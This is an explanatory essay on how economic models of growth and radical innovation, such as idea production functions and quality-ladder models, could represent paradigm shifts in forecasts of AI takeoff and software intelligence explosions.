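# Using economic models of radical innovation to represent AI paradigm shifts

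## What growth models and takeoff models are

Growth models are mathematical explanations of why output per person rises over time. In most modern ones, growth comes mainly from ideas, because research yields better techniques that let the same workers produce more. AI forecasters use the same equations in takeoff models, which describe how fast AI capability grows as AI takes over AI research. These models treat AI research as a small economy whose product is better AI and whose workers are increasingly AI systems.

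These equations suit steady improvement, but it is less clear that they suit a change of approach, where researchers drop one way of building AI for another. Economists have formal models of such changes in other technologies, and takeoff modelers might use those too.

### The idea production function

The starting point is the economist Paul Romer's observation that ideas are nonrival, meaning that any number of people can use the same idea at once. *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones 2021) gives the example of a spreadsheet program. Once someone has written the code, a million workers can use it, but giving each of them a computer takes a million computers. Income per person therefore depends on the total stock of ideas, and so on how many people are looking for new ones.

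Many models that followed Romer's implied that a larger research workforce would bring permanently faster growth. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that the record of the industrialised economies contradicts this, and proposed a modified model. Its central equation, in the notation of Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, but with R for research effort, is

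dA/dt = δ · R^λ · A^(1−β)

This is the idea production function, which gives the rate of technical progress from research effort and the level of technology already reached. A is the level of technology, and dA/dt is how fast it is rising. R is the research effort at a given moment, which in the simplest version is the number of researchers, and δ is a constant for how productive each researcher is. The exponent λ measures how much parallel research adds. At λ = 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress, but at λ = 0.5 it makes progress only about 1.4 times as fast, because people duplicate each other's work and get in each other's way. The exponent β measures how fast ideas get harder to find.

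What β does is easier to see after dividing both sides by A, which turns the equation into one for the percentage growth rate:

growth rate of A = δ · R^λ · A^(−β)

If β were zero, a fixed number of researchers could keep technology growing at the same percentage forever. When β is above zero, each advance makes the next 1 per cent improvement harder to achieve, so research effort has to grow to keep the growth rate constant. Suppose research effort R grows at n per cent a year and technology A at g per cent. The growth rate stays constant only if R^λ rises as fast as A^β, which requires λn = βg, or g = (λ/β)·n.

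The ratio λ/β, called the returns to research or r, is the number of times technology doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. This is exact when effort grows at a steady rate. One example is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Chip density grew about 35 per cent a year for about four decades, and Jones reports in his 2021 survey that by the end each doubling took 18 times the research effort it had taken in the early 1970s. He puts β at about 0.2. With λ at 1, r is about 5, so each doubling of research effort produced roughly five doublings of density. For the United States economy as a whole, he gets a β of about 3, again with λ at 1, so r is about one third. This wide gap is a good reason not to apply one technology's r to another without data.

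### Closing the loop

In these models, better technology makes people richer, but the supply of researchers still depends mostly on population size. AI research could avoid that limit because the AI it produces can do research.

Software progress means all AI progress that does not come from more computing power, such as better algorithms, data and training methods. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) also include better research management and new paradigms. Modellers combine software and hardware into a single measure called effective compute, which is physical computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it. In his 2023 takeoff report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson gives the example that one arithmetic operation spent on training with 2025 software may be worth ten with 2020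 software. On this measure, a developer gains as much from making its software ten times as efficient as from buying ten times as many chips.

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from doing some of the work to doing all of it and more, though writers set the endpoints differently. Davidson counts the years from AI that could readily automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* measures from human-level AI to superintelligence. The simple loop below covers the later period, since it assumes that AI already does all the research.

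Let A now stand for the efficiency of AI software, and suppose that AI systems do research as well as human experts. The number of AI researchers a developer can run is then its computing power, C, times A. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips run twice as many researchers. Putting C·A in place of R, as Ord does, gives

dA/dt = δ · C^λ · A^(1+λ−β)

growth rate of A = δ · C^λ · A^(λ−β)

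If C is fixed, a doubling of A changes the growth rate in two ways. The research workforce doubles, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, and ideas become harder to find, which divides it by 2^β. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before it. If λ is larger than β, so that r is above 1, the extra workers more than make up for the harder search and each doubling takes less time than the last. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer, and if r is exactly 1, the doubling time stays constant.

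The table shows one case on each side of the line. In both, λ = 1 and the first doubling takes 12 months, so they differ only in how fast ideas get harder to find.

| Doubling of software | Months needed, β = 2/3 (r = 1.5) | Months needed, β = 4/3 (r = 0.75) |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| 2nd | 9.5 | 15.1 |
| 3rd | 7.6 | 19.0 |
| 4th | 6.0 | 24.0 |
| 5th | 4.8 | 30.2 |
| 6th | 3.8 | 38.1 |
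| 7th | 3.0 | 48.0 |
| All seven (a 128-fold gain) | 46.6 | 186.5 |

A grows 128-fold in just under four years in one column and in fifteen and a half years in the other. Even in the slower column, A keeps rising, roughly as the cube of time. Diminishing returns of this sort make each doubling take longer than the last, but a model in which progress stops would need a different equation.

Chan and colleagues cite estimates of r by Ho and Whitfill, based on the history of three subfields of AI research, with central values from 1.2 to 1.9. They also stress that the data are thin and the modelling assumptions stylised. An r of 1.5 is therefore a fair illustration for AI, but not a reliable estimate.

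In the fast column, the doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many fit into about 58 months, at which point A becomes infinite. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this to happen, and treats the infinity as a sign that some force outside the model must take over first. One such force is delay. The equation assumes that every improvement contributes to further progress immediately, but in practice each pass through the loop of designing, training and deploying takes time. By the seventh row, software is doubling every three months, and large training runs can already take that long or longer. Ord shows that if each pass through the loop has a minimum length, growth can still outpace any exponential, but it cannot reach infinity in finite time.

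The direction of change is also separate from the starting speed. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI matches expert researchers at running costs like today's, one leading developer's computing power could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. Such companies now employ thousands. A thousandfold jump in R would multiply the pace of progress by about 32 even with λ as low as 0.5, whether r was above or below 1. The value of r determines whether progress then speeds up or slows down.

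All of this depends on AI labour being the only research input that matters. Researchers also need computing power for experiments. If useful experiments must grow along with the largest training runs, a bigger AI workforce will spend its time waiting for chips, and r above 1 will not be enough for acceleration. Chan and colleagues call the evidence on this point mixed.

Full automation may not be necessary for explosive growth. Jones works out a version in which machines do a share of research tasks and people do the rest, and growth explodes once the machines' share reaches β. If β is 2/3, machines would need to do only two thirds of the tasks. Jones is wary of this result because microscopes, computers and DNA sequencers have been automating parts of research for a century, and growth in the United States has not sped up.

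Another, subtler limitation is that A in this loop measures how cheaply a developer can run researchers of a given quality. Ord points out that the result is really an explosion of labour, and that the model leaves out what more intelligent researchers could do.

### Paradigms, refinement and discovery

So far A has been a single number that research raises. The historian of science Thomas Kuhn argued in 1962 that science advances unevenly. For long stretches researchers do what he called normal science, solving puzzles within a framework they all accept, which he called a paradigm. Now and then a revolution replaces the paradigm. In 1982 the economist Giovanni Dosi applied the idea to technology.

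Coccia (2006) compares the two schemes in *Classifications of Innovations Survey and Future Directions*. Steady improvement of a technology follows a trajectory, the direction of advance within a technological paradigm, and corresponds to Kuhn's normal science. Discontinuities are associated with the emergence of a new paradigm. Coccia says the analogy is loose, but it gives a workable definition of a paradigm as a shared approach to a technical problem that determines which improvements researchers look for and how far those improvements can go. Refinement improves the present paradigm, while discovery, or radical innovation, opens a new one.

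Computer hardware has had both refinement and radical innovation. Early electronic computers switched signals with vacuum tubes, which engineers refined by making them smaller and more reliable. The transistor, which physicists at Bell Labs first built in 1947, did the same job with a piece of semiconductor. It came out of research on the physics of solids, and improving vacuum tubes would not have led to it. Once chips packed with transistors had become the standard approach, refinement resumed, and Moore's law describes its pace.

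The example also shows that the number of paradigms depends on the scale at which one counts. Moore's law can be seen as one paradigm lasting decades, but an engineer who works on the light sources that print the circuits would count several. Economists also disagree over scale. Coccia notes that Carlota Perez uses "techno-economic paradigm" for upheavals that reorganise most of the economy and come perhaps twice a century, which are far larger events than the replacement of one component. Any claim about how often paradigms arrive therefore needs a definition of "paradigm".

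A model has to treat the date of a discovery as random because nobody can know it in advance. The usual choice is a Poisson process, in which an event has the same small chance of happening in every short interval, regardless of when the last one happened. The arrival rate, h, is the expected number of events per year. If new paradigms arrive at a rate of h = 0.1, the average wait for one is ten years, and the chance of at least one within five years is about 39 per cent.

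Treating h as constant is an assumption, and economic historians have debated a similar one. Gerhard Mensch argued that radical innovations cluster in deep recessions, which would mean that h varies with the state of the economy. Christopher Freeman and Luc Soete, whose work Coccia summarises, did not find support for this, though they agreed that such innovations are spread unevenly over time. This unevenness alone is not evidence against a constant h, because a Poisson process with a constant rate also produces clusters and long gaps by chance.

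Giving a new paradigm a random arrival date doesn't specify what the paradigm changes. It might raise A all at once. In the slow column of the table, an overnight doubling of A would save twelve months, but the next doubling would still take 15.1 months, so the slowdown would continue. A new paradigm might instead make further ideas easier to find. If β fell from 4/3 to 2/3 for all later work, progress would accelerate instead of slowing. The paradigm might also raise a limit on refinement that the equations above do not contain. Or it might change the link between software and the research workforce, if the new approach makes AI researchers better as well as cheaper. The economic models of radical innovation (quality ladders, regime switches, exhaustion and renewal, general-purpose technologies, recombination) differ on which equation should change when a new paradigm arrives.

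## What a new paradigm would change in a takeoff model

Takeoff modellers have mostly avoided that choice by assuming that the present paradigm will last until full automation. Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy states this assumption explicitly, and later models have largely kept it.

### One paradigm from start to finish

Davidson assumes that some amount of computing power would have been enough to train artificial general intelligence (AGI) with the ideas of 2020. By AGI, he means AI that can do practically all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional. In his thought experiment, the experts of 2020 get that much computing power and two to five years to experiment with it. His median guess for the amount is 10^36 arithmetic operations, about 300 billion times as many as in the largest training run he cites.

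Better software matters in this framework only because it reduces the physical compute needed to reach the target. Under the continuous multiplier assumption, every software advance, from a small efficiency tweak to a new architecture, acts like a smooth increase in effective compute per physical operation. The share of tasks that AI can do depends only on effective compute. Davidson's best guess is that AI could do 20 per cent of cognitive tasks after a training run worth 10^32 operations in 2020 terms, and all of them at 10^36. He says explicitly that AGI arrives by scaling and improving approaches "within the current ML paradigm".

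He did consider jumps, giving about a 6 per cent chance to a substantial discontinuity around the human range, meaning more than ten years of progress, at previous rates, arriving at once. His simulation could not produce such an event, so he adjusted its results by eye and put about 10 per cent more probability on a takeoff of under a year, mostly because of possible jumps. No equation describes how a jump happens or what follows it. The *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, which sets out the mathematics, has three production functions, for goods and services, hardware research and software research. Their inputs are capital, labour, effective compute, the level of automation and general productivity.

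### The software loop with a limit

Davidson's next papers, for the research organisation Forethought, deal with the period after AI has taken over AI research. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which he wrote with Daniel Eth, also counts ideas for new paradigms, such as deep learning, as software. Yet Eth and Davidson base their argument on "business as usual" improvements and stress that it needs no discontinuous jump. Their model includes new paradigms but does not distinguish them from refinements.

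The companion paper, Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Thomas Houlden, turns the argument into a simulation. It keeps the idea production function, but research effort R now depends on computing power as well as labour:

R = L^α · C^(1−α)

L = A × a constant

Here L is the cognitive labour that AI systems supply, and C is the fixed amount of computing power available for experiments. The exponents α and 1−α are the weights on labour and compute, respectively. At α = 0.5, doubling labour multiplies research effort R by only about 1.4, because each researcher has half as much computing power to experiment with.

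With R defined this way, each doubling of software takes 2^(β−λα) times as long as the one before, instead of 2^(β−λ). Two abbreviations simplify this. Let p = λα, which is the number of times the pace of progress doubles when parallel labour doubles, and let r = λα/β. When labour is the only input, α is 1 and r is the same λ/β as in the simple loop. The rule becomes

next doubling time = present doubling time × 2^(p(1/r − 1))

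As before, progress accelerates when r is above 1. But in this model r does not stay put. Software must eventually reach some limit, since no program could make a pocket calculator think like an expert. The simulation therefore lowers r by the same amount after every doubling, and r reaches zero at the limit:

next r = present r − (starting r ÷ number of doublings from start to limit)

The paper calls this rule very specific and says it could be wrong in either direction. Returns might collapse long before the limit, or they might hold up until software is within a factor of ten of it.

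They run the simulation many times with values drawn from these ranges:

| Parameter | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Returns to research, r, at the start | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the limit, in factors of ten | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Effect of parallel labour, p | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The initial speed-up comes from replacing each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast. This raises research labour 900-fold, but with α at 0.5 and λ at 0.6, progress speeds up only about 15-fold. The faster thinking contributes a factor of about 5.5, and the extra copies a factor of about 2.8. Estimates that draw on surveys and interviews with AI researchers range from 10 to 28. The model uses a median of 8, partly because weaker AI systems will already have found some of the easy improvements.

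Davidson and Houlden base their value for r on image recognition data from the research group Epoch AI, in which each doubling of the number of researchers went with about 1.4 doublings of training efficiency. They raise this to about 4 to include new capabilities and improvements made after training. They then cut it to 3 because computing power for experiments will no longer grow, to 1.7 because the scale of hardware will no longer grow, and to 1.2 because ideas will be harder to find by 2030. The cut for hardware scale is especially relevant to paradigms. They make it because each new scale of hardware may have given researchers a new set of easy improvements. If so, the historical r already includes gains from repeatedly opening up new areas of research as well as from steady refinement, and adding new paradigms to the model without removing those gains from r would count some of the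 same progress twice.

The paper estimates the distance to the limit by comparing AI with the human brain. It assumes that training the first AI to fully automate research takes 10^28 operations, against an estimated 10^24 for a human lifetime of learning. That leaves about four orders of magnitude before AI learns as efficiently as a person, or two to six given the uncertainty. The paper adds another four to ten for ways AI could surpass the brain, such as better training data and learning rules that biology cannot implement. It acknowledges that this involves a fair amount of guesswork.

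The simulation gives about a 60 per cent chance that software alone produces at least three years of AI progress within one year, and about a 20 per cent chance that it produces at least ten. The chances of the same amounts within four months are about 40 and 10 per cent. A year of progress here means a year at recent rates from chips and software together. The paper attributes half of that progress to software, so three years of AI progress requires six years' worth of software progress.

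Forethought also lists possibilities that the smooth trends leave out. Superhuman AI might find a radically different form of progress, or the current paradigm might stop yielding progress soon after AI takes over the research. Forethought concludes that it underestimates the tails in both directions. Its central claim rules out a thirtyfold speed-up over a year only "absent a major paradigm shift".

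The model's limit applies to all possible software, so it does not supply the missing lower tail. A single paradigm may have a much lower ceiling. Under the model's rule for r, progress accelerates only over the first 1 − 1/r of the distance to the limit, measured in doublings and using the starting value of r. For r = 1.2, that is one sixth of the distance. If the limit is eleven factors of ten away, software improves almost 70-fold before progress starts to slow. If refining the present paradigm can yield only a hundredfold gain, progress starts to slow after software has improved by a factor of about 2.2.

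### Models since 2025

The newer AI Futures Model, which the forecasters behind the scenario *AI 2027* released in December 2025, separates coding from research taste (skill at choosing and interpreting experiments). It extrapolates the trend in the length of programming tasks that AI can complete to predict when coding will be automated. The model has no variable for new paradigms, though one of the forecasters has wondered whether to give them a percentage chance per year of changing the slope of that trend, which would amount to an arrival rate, h. He also expects paradigm shifts to come soon after automation has sped up research, in which case h should rise with research effort.

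*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models a network of research sectors in which progress in one raises productivity in others, while higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these technological and economic feedback loops together overcome diminishing returns. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and automating 5 per cent of other sectors leads to infinite growth within six years. A new paradigm could make the condition for explosive growth easier to meet by weakening diminishing returns in one sector or by strengthening a link between two, for instance if it produced AI that was unusually good at designing chips. But the paper calibrates its simulation to trends in AI progress, which come from existing paradigms.

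### Where a shift could enter

A new paradigm could change the level of software, the returns r, the ceiling, the weights on labour and compute, or the set of research tasks that AI can do. Each change would look different on a graph of software efficiency against cumulative research effort. If the graph used calendar time instead, faster progress from a burst of hiring could be mistaken for a better paradigm.

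A change in **the level of software** (A) alone would appear as a step, after which the curve would continue on its old course. Such steps do occur. Forethought cites an analysis of improvements made after training, such as better prompting or access to tools. Single innovations often improved performance in a particular domain as much as using five times the training compute would have, and occasionally as much as using about 100 times. Most researchers would call these refinements, so a large step is weak evidence of a new paradigm.

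If a new paradigm changes **the returns to research** (r), the curve bends and stays bent. A bend takes longer to recognise than a step, because r can be inferred only by comparing one doubling with the next. The bend could also be downwards. Eth and Davidson looked at algorithms of all kinds on very large problems to get a sense of how fast a very different type of AI might improve. Close to half of the algorithm families had seen practically no efficiency gains over several decades, while around a quarter had doubled in efficiency every year or faster on average. A paradigm that starts well could belong to either group.

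Since r = λα/β, the natural way to raise r is to lower β. But in the idea production function, changing β also changes the growth rate immediately, by an amount that depends on the arbitrary units of A. The doubling-time rule avoids this by carrying over the last doubling time and changing only what follows.

If a new paradigm raised the ceiling, a curve that had begun to flatten would steepen again and later flatten at a higher level. In the Forethought model, a higher ceiling also raises r, because r depends on the share of the distance to the ceiling that remains. Suppose r started at 1.2 and has fallen to 0.6 because software is halfway to the ceiling. If a new paradigm triples the total distance, software has covered only a sixth of it and r recovers to 1.0. Progress then stops slowing down, at least for the moment. An observer might mistake this for a permanent rise in r until the curve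 flattened again.

**The weights on labour and compute.** Some approaches to AI need giant training runs to test an idea, while others might let researchers learn a lot from theory or small experiments. The model can represent this difference by changing α, the weight on labour. At the median values λ = 0.6 and β = 0.25, α = 0.5 gives r = 1.2. Lowering α to 0.3 gives r = 0.72, and raising it to 0.7 gives r = 1.68. Progress accelerates when r is above 1, which requires α above about 0.42, so a modest change in how much experiments matter can decide whether progress accelerates. If α rose, comparisons between laboratories would show extra researchers adding more to progress than before and extra chips adding less. A new paradigm might also change how easily labour can replace compute, which the equation for R holds fixed.

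**The set of tasks.** A new approach might let AI do research tasks that present systems cannot do at any price. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates the share of AI research tasks that AI can perform from the output per unit of compute on those tasks. It objects to models in which enough first-year students would eventually do better research than Alec Radford, a leading AI researcher. If a new approach expanded the set of tasks, the data would show success on some class of tasks staying near zero however much compute developers used, then rising after a change of method. The effect on research could be large even if the class is small. In Davidson's 2023 framework, automating half of all research tasks at least doubles output because people can concentrate on the rest, and automating three quarters at least quadruples it. The last tasks to be automated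 therefore raise output the most. The Forethought simulation begins with AI doing all the tasks, so it cannot represent an increase in the share. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) leaves research taste and vision for future extensions.

### Why a jump in level is not enough

The easiest way to add breakthroughs to a takeoff model is to let A jump at random moments, but this gives misleading results for what happens after a breakthrough. Random jumps need no new variable and fit the habit of measuring every advance in effective compute.

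Suppose a breakthrough makes software ten times as good overnight. Applying the doubling-time rule to a tenfold gain instead of a twofold one, and leaving the ceiling aside for now, multiplies the next doubling time by

10^(p(1/r − 1))

With p = 0.3 and r = 0.7, this is about 1.34, so the next doubling takes about a third longer after the advance than it would have taken just before it. Ten times as much AI labour doubles the pace of research, since 10^0.3 is about 2. But in the equation, ideas also become harder to find, by a factor of 10^β, which is about 2.7 for these values. Dividing the second factor by the first gives the 1.34.

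The second part is the mistake. In ordinary progress, software improves because researchers have used up the easier ideas, so a high A is a fair sign that the remaining ideas are hard. This no longer holds after a discovery, because nobody has yet searched the new paradigm. Its first improvements should be relatively easy, as they were when engineers began to refine the transistor. The model uses the single number A to represent both how much research labour the chips can supply and how thoroughly researchers have exhausted their present approach, but after a discovery the first can be high while the second is low.

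The table compares four treatments of the same event, in months per doubling. In all four, p = 0.3, r starts at 0.7, and the next doubling would have taken three months without a breakthrough. The first three rows keep r at 0.7, and there is no ceiling.

| What the breakthrough does | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | All five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No breakthrough | 3.0 | 3.3 | 3.6 | 3.9 | 4.3 | 18.1 |
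| Software jumps tenfold | 4.0 | 4.4 | 4.8 | 5.3 | 5.8 | 24.3 |
| Software jumps tenfold, ideas no harder to find than before | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 9.1 |
| No jump, but r rises to 1.2 | 3.0 | 2.9 | 2.8 | 2.7 | 2.6 | 14.0 |

In the second row, the developer skips about eleven months of refinement on the same slowing curve. This is the right way to model a refinement that comes all at once, such as a better training method whose discovery uses up an easy idea. In the third row, the same jump does not make further research harder, and the next five doublings take nine months instead of twenty-four. Even this may understate the speedup, because a new paradigm could make ideas easier to find than they were before the jump. But some of the old difficulty may carry over, for example if good training data remain scarce under any approach.

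The problem is easier to miss when r is above 1. At r = 1.2, the tenfold jump multiplies the next doubling time by 0.89, so progress speeds up, as one would expect after a breakthrough. Ideas still become 1.8 times as hard to find in the equation, but the extra labour more than offsets this.

The falling r adds a further distortion. If the limit is ten factors of ten away, a tenfold jump covers a tenth of the distance and takes r from 1.2 to 1.08. Progress stops accelerating when r reaches 1, after about 1.7 factors of ten, so a single jump covers three fifths of the distance over which progress accelerates. A modeller who added a few such jumps to fill in the upper tail would bring the slowdown closer with each one.

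## Quality ladders and random arrival

Quality-ladder models, a standard type of economic growth model, treat technological progress as a series of random jumps. A product has a sequence of possible versions, each better than the last by the same factor, and research moves it up one version at a time at unpredictable times. The best-known model of this type is in Aghion and Howitt (1992), *A Model of Growth Through Creative Destruction*. Creative destruction is Joseph Schumpeter's term for growth in which each innovation earns its inventor a profit by eliminating someone else's.

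### Research, profit and displacement

Aghion, Akcigit and Howitt (2014), in *The Schumpeterian Model*, derive the model in steps. The economy has L workers, of whom R do research and the rest make the product. Innovations follow a Poisson process whose arrival rate rises in proportion to research:

h = η · R

Here η is the expected number of innovations per researcher per year. Each innovation multiplies productivity by the step size, γ, and makes the innovator the only seller of the best version. Her profit is a fixed fraction, m, of the wages she pays production workers. It stays constant until the next innovation and then drops to zero.

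At an interest rate ρ, a permanent profit would be worth profit/ρ. Because the innovator may lose everything at any moment, the value is lower:

value of an innovation = yearly profit ÷ (ρ + h)

With interest at 5 per cent, a permanent profit is worth 20 years' earnings. If innovations arrive once every five years on average, so that h = 0.2, the value falls to four years' earnings. If they arrive four times a year, the value falls to about three months' earnings.

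People choose between production, which pays a wage, and research, which pays η times the value of the next innovation on average. If both kinds of work have takers, they must pay the same. Wages and profits both rise by a factor of γ with each innovation, so the condition for a steady amount of research is

1 = η · m · γ · (L − R) ÷ (ρ + η·R)

Suppose there are 100 workers, η = 0.01, m = 0.25, γ = 2 and ρ = 0.05. The equation then gives 30 people in research and h = 0.3, or one doubling of productivity every 3.3 years. If investors expected to keep their profits forever, 90 people would work in research.

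In this model, later research by others lowers the value of an innovation, so people do less research today if they expect more of it tomorrow. Aghion and Howitt found that this can produce cycles in which research effort rises and falls instead of settling at a steady level.

A similar effect could slow an AI takeoff. A developer that expects its next system to be obsolete within three months has less reason to pay for a large training run. Forethought's simulation leaves out this decision, because it fixes the amount of computing power and has AI do research regardless of what it earns. But the effect is probably weaker for AI than for ordinary products, because the innovator in the quality-ladder model gains only from sales, whereas an AI developer can also use its new system to do research.

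### The mean and variance of growth

Each innovation adds ln γ to the logarithm of productivity, so growth over a year depends only on how many innovations arrive. To find the mean and variance of that number, divide the year into k very short intervals, each with a chance h/k of containing an innovation. The expected number is k · h/k = h. The variance of a single yes-or-no event with probability h/k is (h/k)(1 − h/k), and because the intervals are independent, their variances add up to h(1 − h/k). As the intervals get shorter, this approaches h, so the number of innovations has the same mean and variance. Multiplying each innovation by ln γ gives

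mean log growth per year = h · ln γ

variance of log growth per year = h · (ln γ)²

Mean growth depends on the frequency of steps times their size, but the variance depends on the square of the size. A few large steps can therefore produce the same average growth as many small ones, but with far more uncertainty. In all three rows of the table, software doubles every three months on average.

| Steps a year (h) | Step size (γ) | Mean log growth a year | Standard deviation a year | Chance of a year without a step |
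|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 2.77 | 1.4 | 2% |
| 0.8 | 32 | 2.77 | 3.1 | 45% |
| 0.2 | 2^20, about a million | 2.77 | 6.2 | 82% |

In the first row, software usually improves by between 15 and 25 doublings over five years. In the last row, there is a 37 per cent chance that it does not improve at all, a 37 per cent chance that it improves by exactly one step, and a 26 per cent chance that it improves by two or more. The uncertainty shrinks relative to the mean over longer periods, but slowly. The ratio of standard deviation to mean over T years is 1/√(hT), which is 22 per cent after five years in the first row. In the last row, the ratio takes a century to fall to that level. Takeoff models usually cover a few years or decades, so if paradigms arrive this rarely, the average rate is a poor guide to what will happen.

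A slow period does not make a fast one more likely either. In Aghion and Howitt's model, the log of output follows a random walk with drift, so it rises on average, but growth does not speed up later to offset a slow period.

Simulations of such a ladder should average the logarithm of software efficiency, or report the median, instead of averaging the level itself. The expected level after T years is e^(hT(γ−1)) times the starting level. For the first row, this is a 55-fold gain in a year, against a 16-fold gain at the mean log growth rate. For the last row, the expected gain has about 91,000 digits, even though no step arrives in 82 per cent of the simulated years. That average comes almost entirely from extremely unlikely runs with a great many steps.

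### One ladder or many

In Aghion and Howitt's model, each innovation improves every product at once. Grossman and Helpman objected in *Quality Ladders in the Theory of Growth* (1989, published 1991) that one successful innovator would then hold a monopoly across the whole economy. They gave each product its own quality ladder and let researchers race to improve all the products at the same time. Each product still improves at random times, but there are so many products that a predictable share of them moves up a rung in any short period, and the economy grows smoothly at a rate of h · ln γ.

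If AI software consisted of M independent components with equal weight in the logarithm of total efficiency, the variance of growth would be h(ln γ)²/M. With 100 components, even the million-fold steps in the last row of the table would give a standard deviation of only 0.62 a year. A smooth record of efficiency gains is therefore compatible with large jumps in individual components. It is weaker evidence about paradigms, which can change many components together. Aghion and Howitt's single ladder is the closer analogy for a new approach to AI as a whole, where averaging across components does not smooth growth.

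### What the present leader stands to gain

How much an innovator can charge depends on whether the innovation is drastic. An innovation is drastic if the new version is so much better that its owner can charge the monopoly price without losing customers to the old version. Suppose the monopoly price is 1.5 times the cost of production, and the owner of the old version can cut his price to cost but no further. If the new version is twice as good, it is the better buy even at 1.5 times cost, so the innovation is drastic. If it is only 1.2 times as good, customers would switch back at that price, so the innovation is non-drastic and she has to charge just under 1.2 times cost. In both cases, the previous leader sells nothing.

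In Grossman and Helpman's model, every innovation is non-drastic. Customers spend a fixed amount on each product regardless of its price, so the leader always wants to charge more than the competition allows. The leader charges γ times cost and keeps a share 1 − 1/γ of what customers spend as profit.

The current leader has less to gain from the next innovation than a newcomer does, because the leader's new profits replace profits it already has. Kenneth Arrow made this argument, and economists call it the replacement effect. In Aghion and Howitt's model, profits rise in proportion to quality, so a leader who innovates gains 1 − 1/γ of what a newcomer would. In Grossman and Helpman's model, a second quality step lets the leader raise its price, but the extra profit is only 1/γ of a newcomer's.

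| Step size (γ) | Leader's gain as a share of a newcomer's, Aghion and Howitt | The same, Grossman and Helpman |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 17% | 83% |
| 2 | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 90% | 10% |

The columns run in opposite directions because the models differ on whether customers spend more when quality improves. If spending is fixed, a leader that is ten times better than its rival keeps 90 per cent of it, and another tenfold improvement raises this only to 99 per cent. If spending on AI keeps growing as AI improves, the first column is the better guide, and a very large breakthrough would be worth almost as much to a leading laboratory as to a start-up. The leader's incentive, relative to a start-up's, would be weakest for modest breakthroughs. A faster race would not change these shares, because with a higher h both old and new profits end sooner.

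Taken literally, both models imply that leaders do no research. Newcomers compete until their research only breaks even, so a leader, who gains less from the same effort, would lose money on it. Leading AI laboratories plainly do research. One possible reason, suggested by Grossman and Helpman, is that past success may let a leader innovate more cheaply. At γ = 2, the leader would need to innovate at less than half a newcomer's cost.

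A leading AI laboratory may well have that advantage when it refines its present method, since it has the code, the trained staff and the experimental results. Much of this may be useless for a different method, so the laboratory is more likely to keep researching but put too little into replacing its present method. There are exceptions. Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues (2026), in *Resetting the Innovation Clock*, use a model in which only newcomers make breakthroughs, but they acknowledge that Kodak, a leader in film, developed the first digital camera.

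Competition also affects the size of the steps newcomers attempt. When Aghion and Howitt let researchers choose the size, they found that the chance to take over a rival's profits made innovations smaller than is best for society. A newcomer with a drastic innovation earns profits in proportion to the step size, γ, while society gains only the improvement, γ − 1. Increasing the step from 1.5 to 3 doubles the newcomer's profit but quadruples the social gain. If the larger step takes three times as long to find, the newcomer will choose the smaller one, even though the larger would be better for society.

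### Unequal steps

Real innovations vary in size, and *Growth through Heterogeneous Innovations* (Akcigit and Kerr, 2018) allows for this with two kinds of research whose step sizes can differ. Internal innovation improves products that a firm already sells, while external innovation creates new products and captures markets from other firms. Using Census Bureau and patent data on American firms, Akcigit and Kerr found that internal innovation grows somewhat faster with firm size than external innovation does.

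This fits the argument about displacement, since large firms have more existing profits to protect. But it is only indirect evidence about paradigms, because external innovation is much broader than discovery and includes ordinary improvements that capture a rival's market.

A takeoff model could use the same idea by running two random processes side by side. If they are independent, their means and variances add. Suppose refinement doubles software three times a year on average, and a rarer kind of innovation improves it 32-fold once every five years on average. The mean is again four doublings a year, three from refinement and one from the rare jumps. Measured in doublings, refinement contributes 3 × 1² = 3 to the variance and the jumps contribute 0.2 × 5² = 5. The jumps therefore account for a quarter of average progress but five eighths of the variance, so a bad estimate of how often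 they occur could distort a forecast of the tails much more than a forecast of the average.

### Rising difficulty

In the basic quality-ladder model, each step is as easy to reach as the one before, so doubling the number of researchers permanently doubles the growth rate. Jones rejected this prediction in 1995. If AI does the research and the research workforce grows in proportion to software efficiency, a step that multiplies efficiency by a million also makes the next step arrive a million times sooner. If the first step took five years, the expected wait for the second would be about two and a half minutes.

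Segerstrom (1998), in *Endogenous Growth without Scale Effects*, set out to explain why the number of patents had stayed roughly constant for thirty years while employment in research and development rose sharply. His answer was that research gets harder. In his model, the arrival rate is

h = η · R ÷ X

where X is an index of difficulty that grows at a rate μ · h. If research effort grows at a rate n, the arrival rate settles where difficulty grows equally fast, at h = n/μ. With effort growing by 10 per cent a year and μ = 0.5, this gives h = 0.2, or one innovation every five years. The number of researchers keeps rising, but the rate of innovation does not, which matches the patent record. If effort stops growing, h falls by half in the next ten years and continues towards zero.

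Mean growth is now (n/μ) · ln γ. This is the formula from Jones's model, g = (λ/β) · n, with λ = 1 and β = μ/ln γ. Segerstrom's ladder therefore has the same long-run average growth as the idea production function, but its innovations arrive at random times.

Li (1998), in a comment on *Endogenous Growth Without Scale Effects*, found a flaw in the difficulty index, X. The index rises with research effort whether or not the research succeeds, so repeated failure makes a project harder. Li argued instead that projects fail more often because they are harder. In his version, difficulty rises only when someone succeeds.

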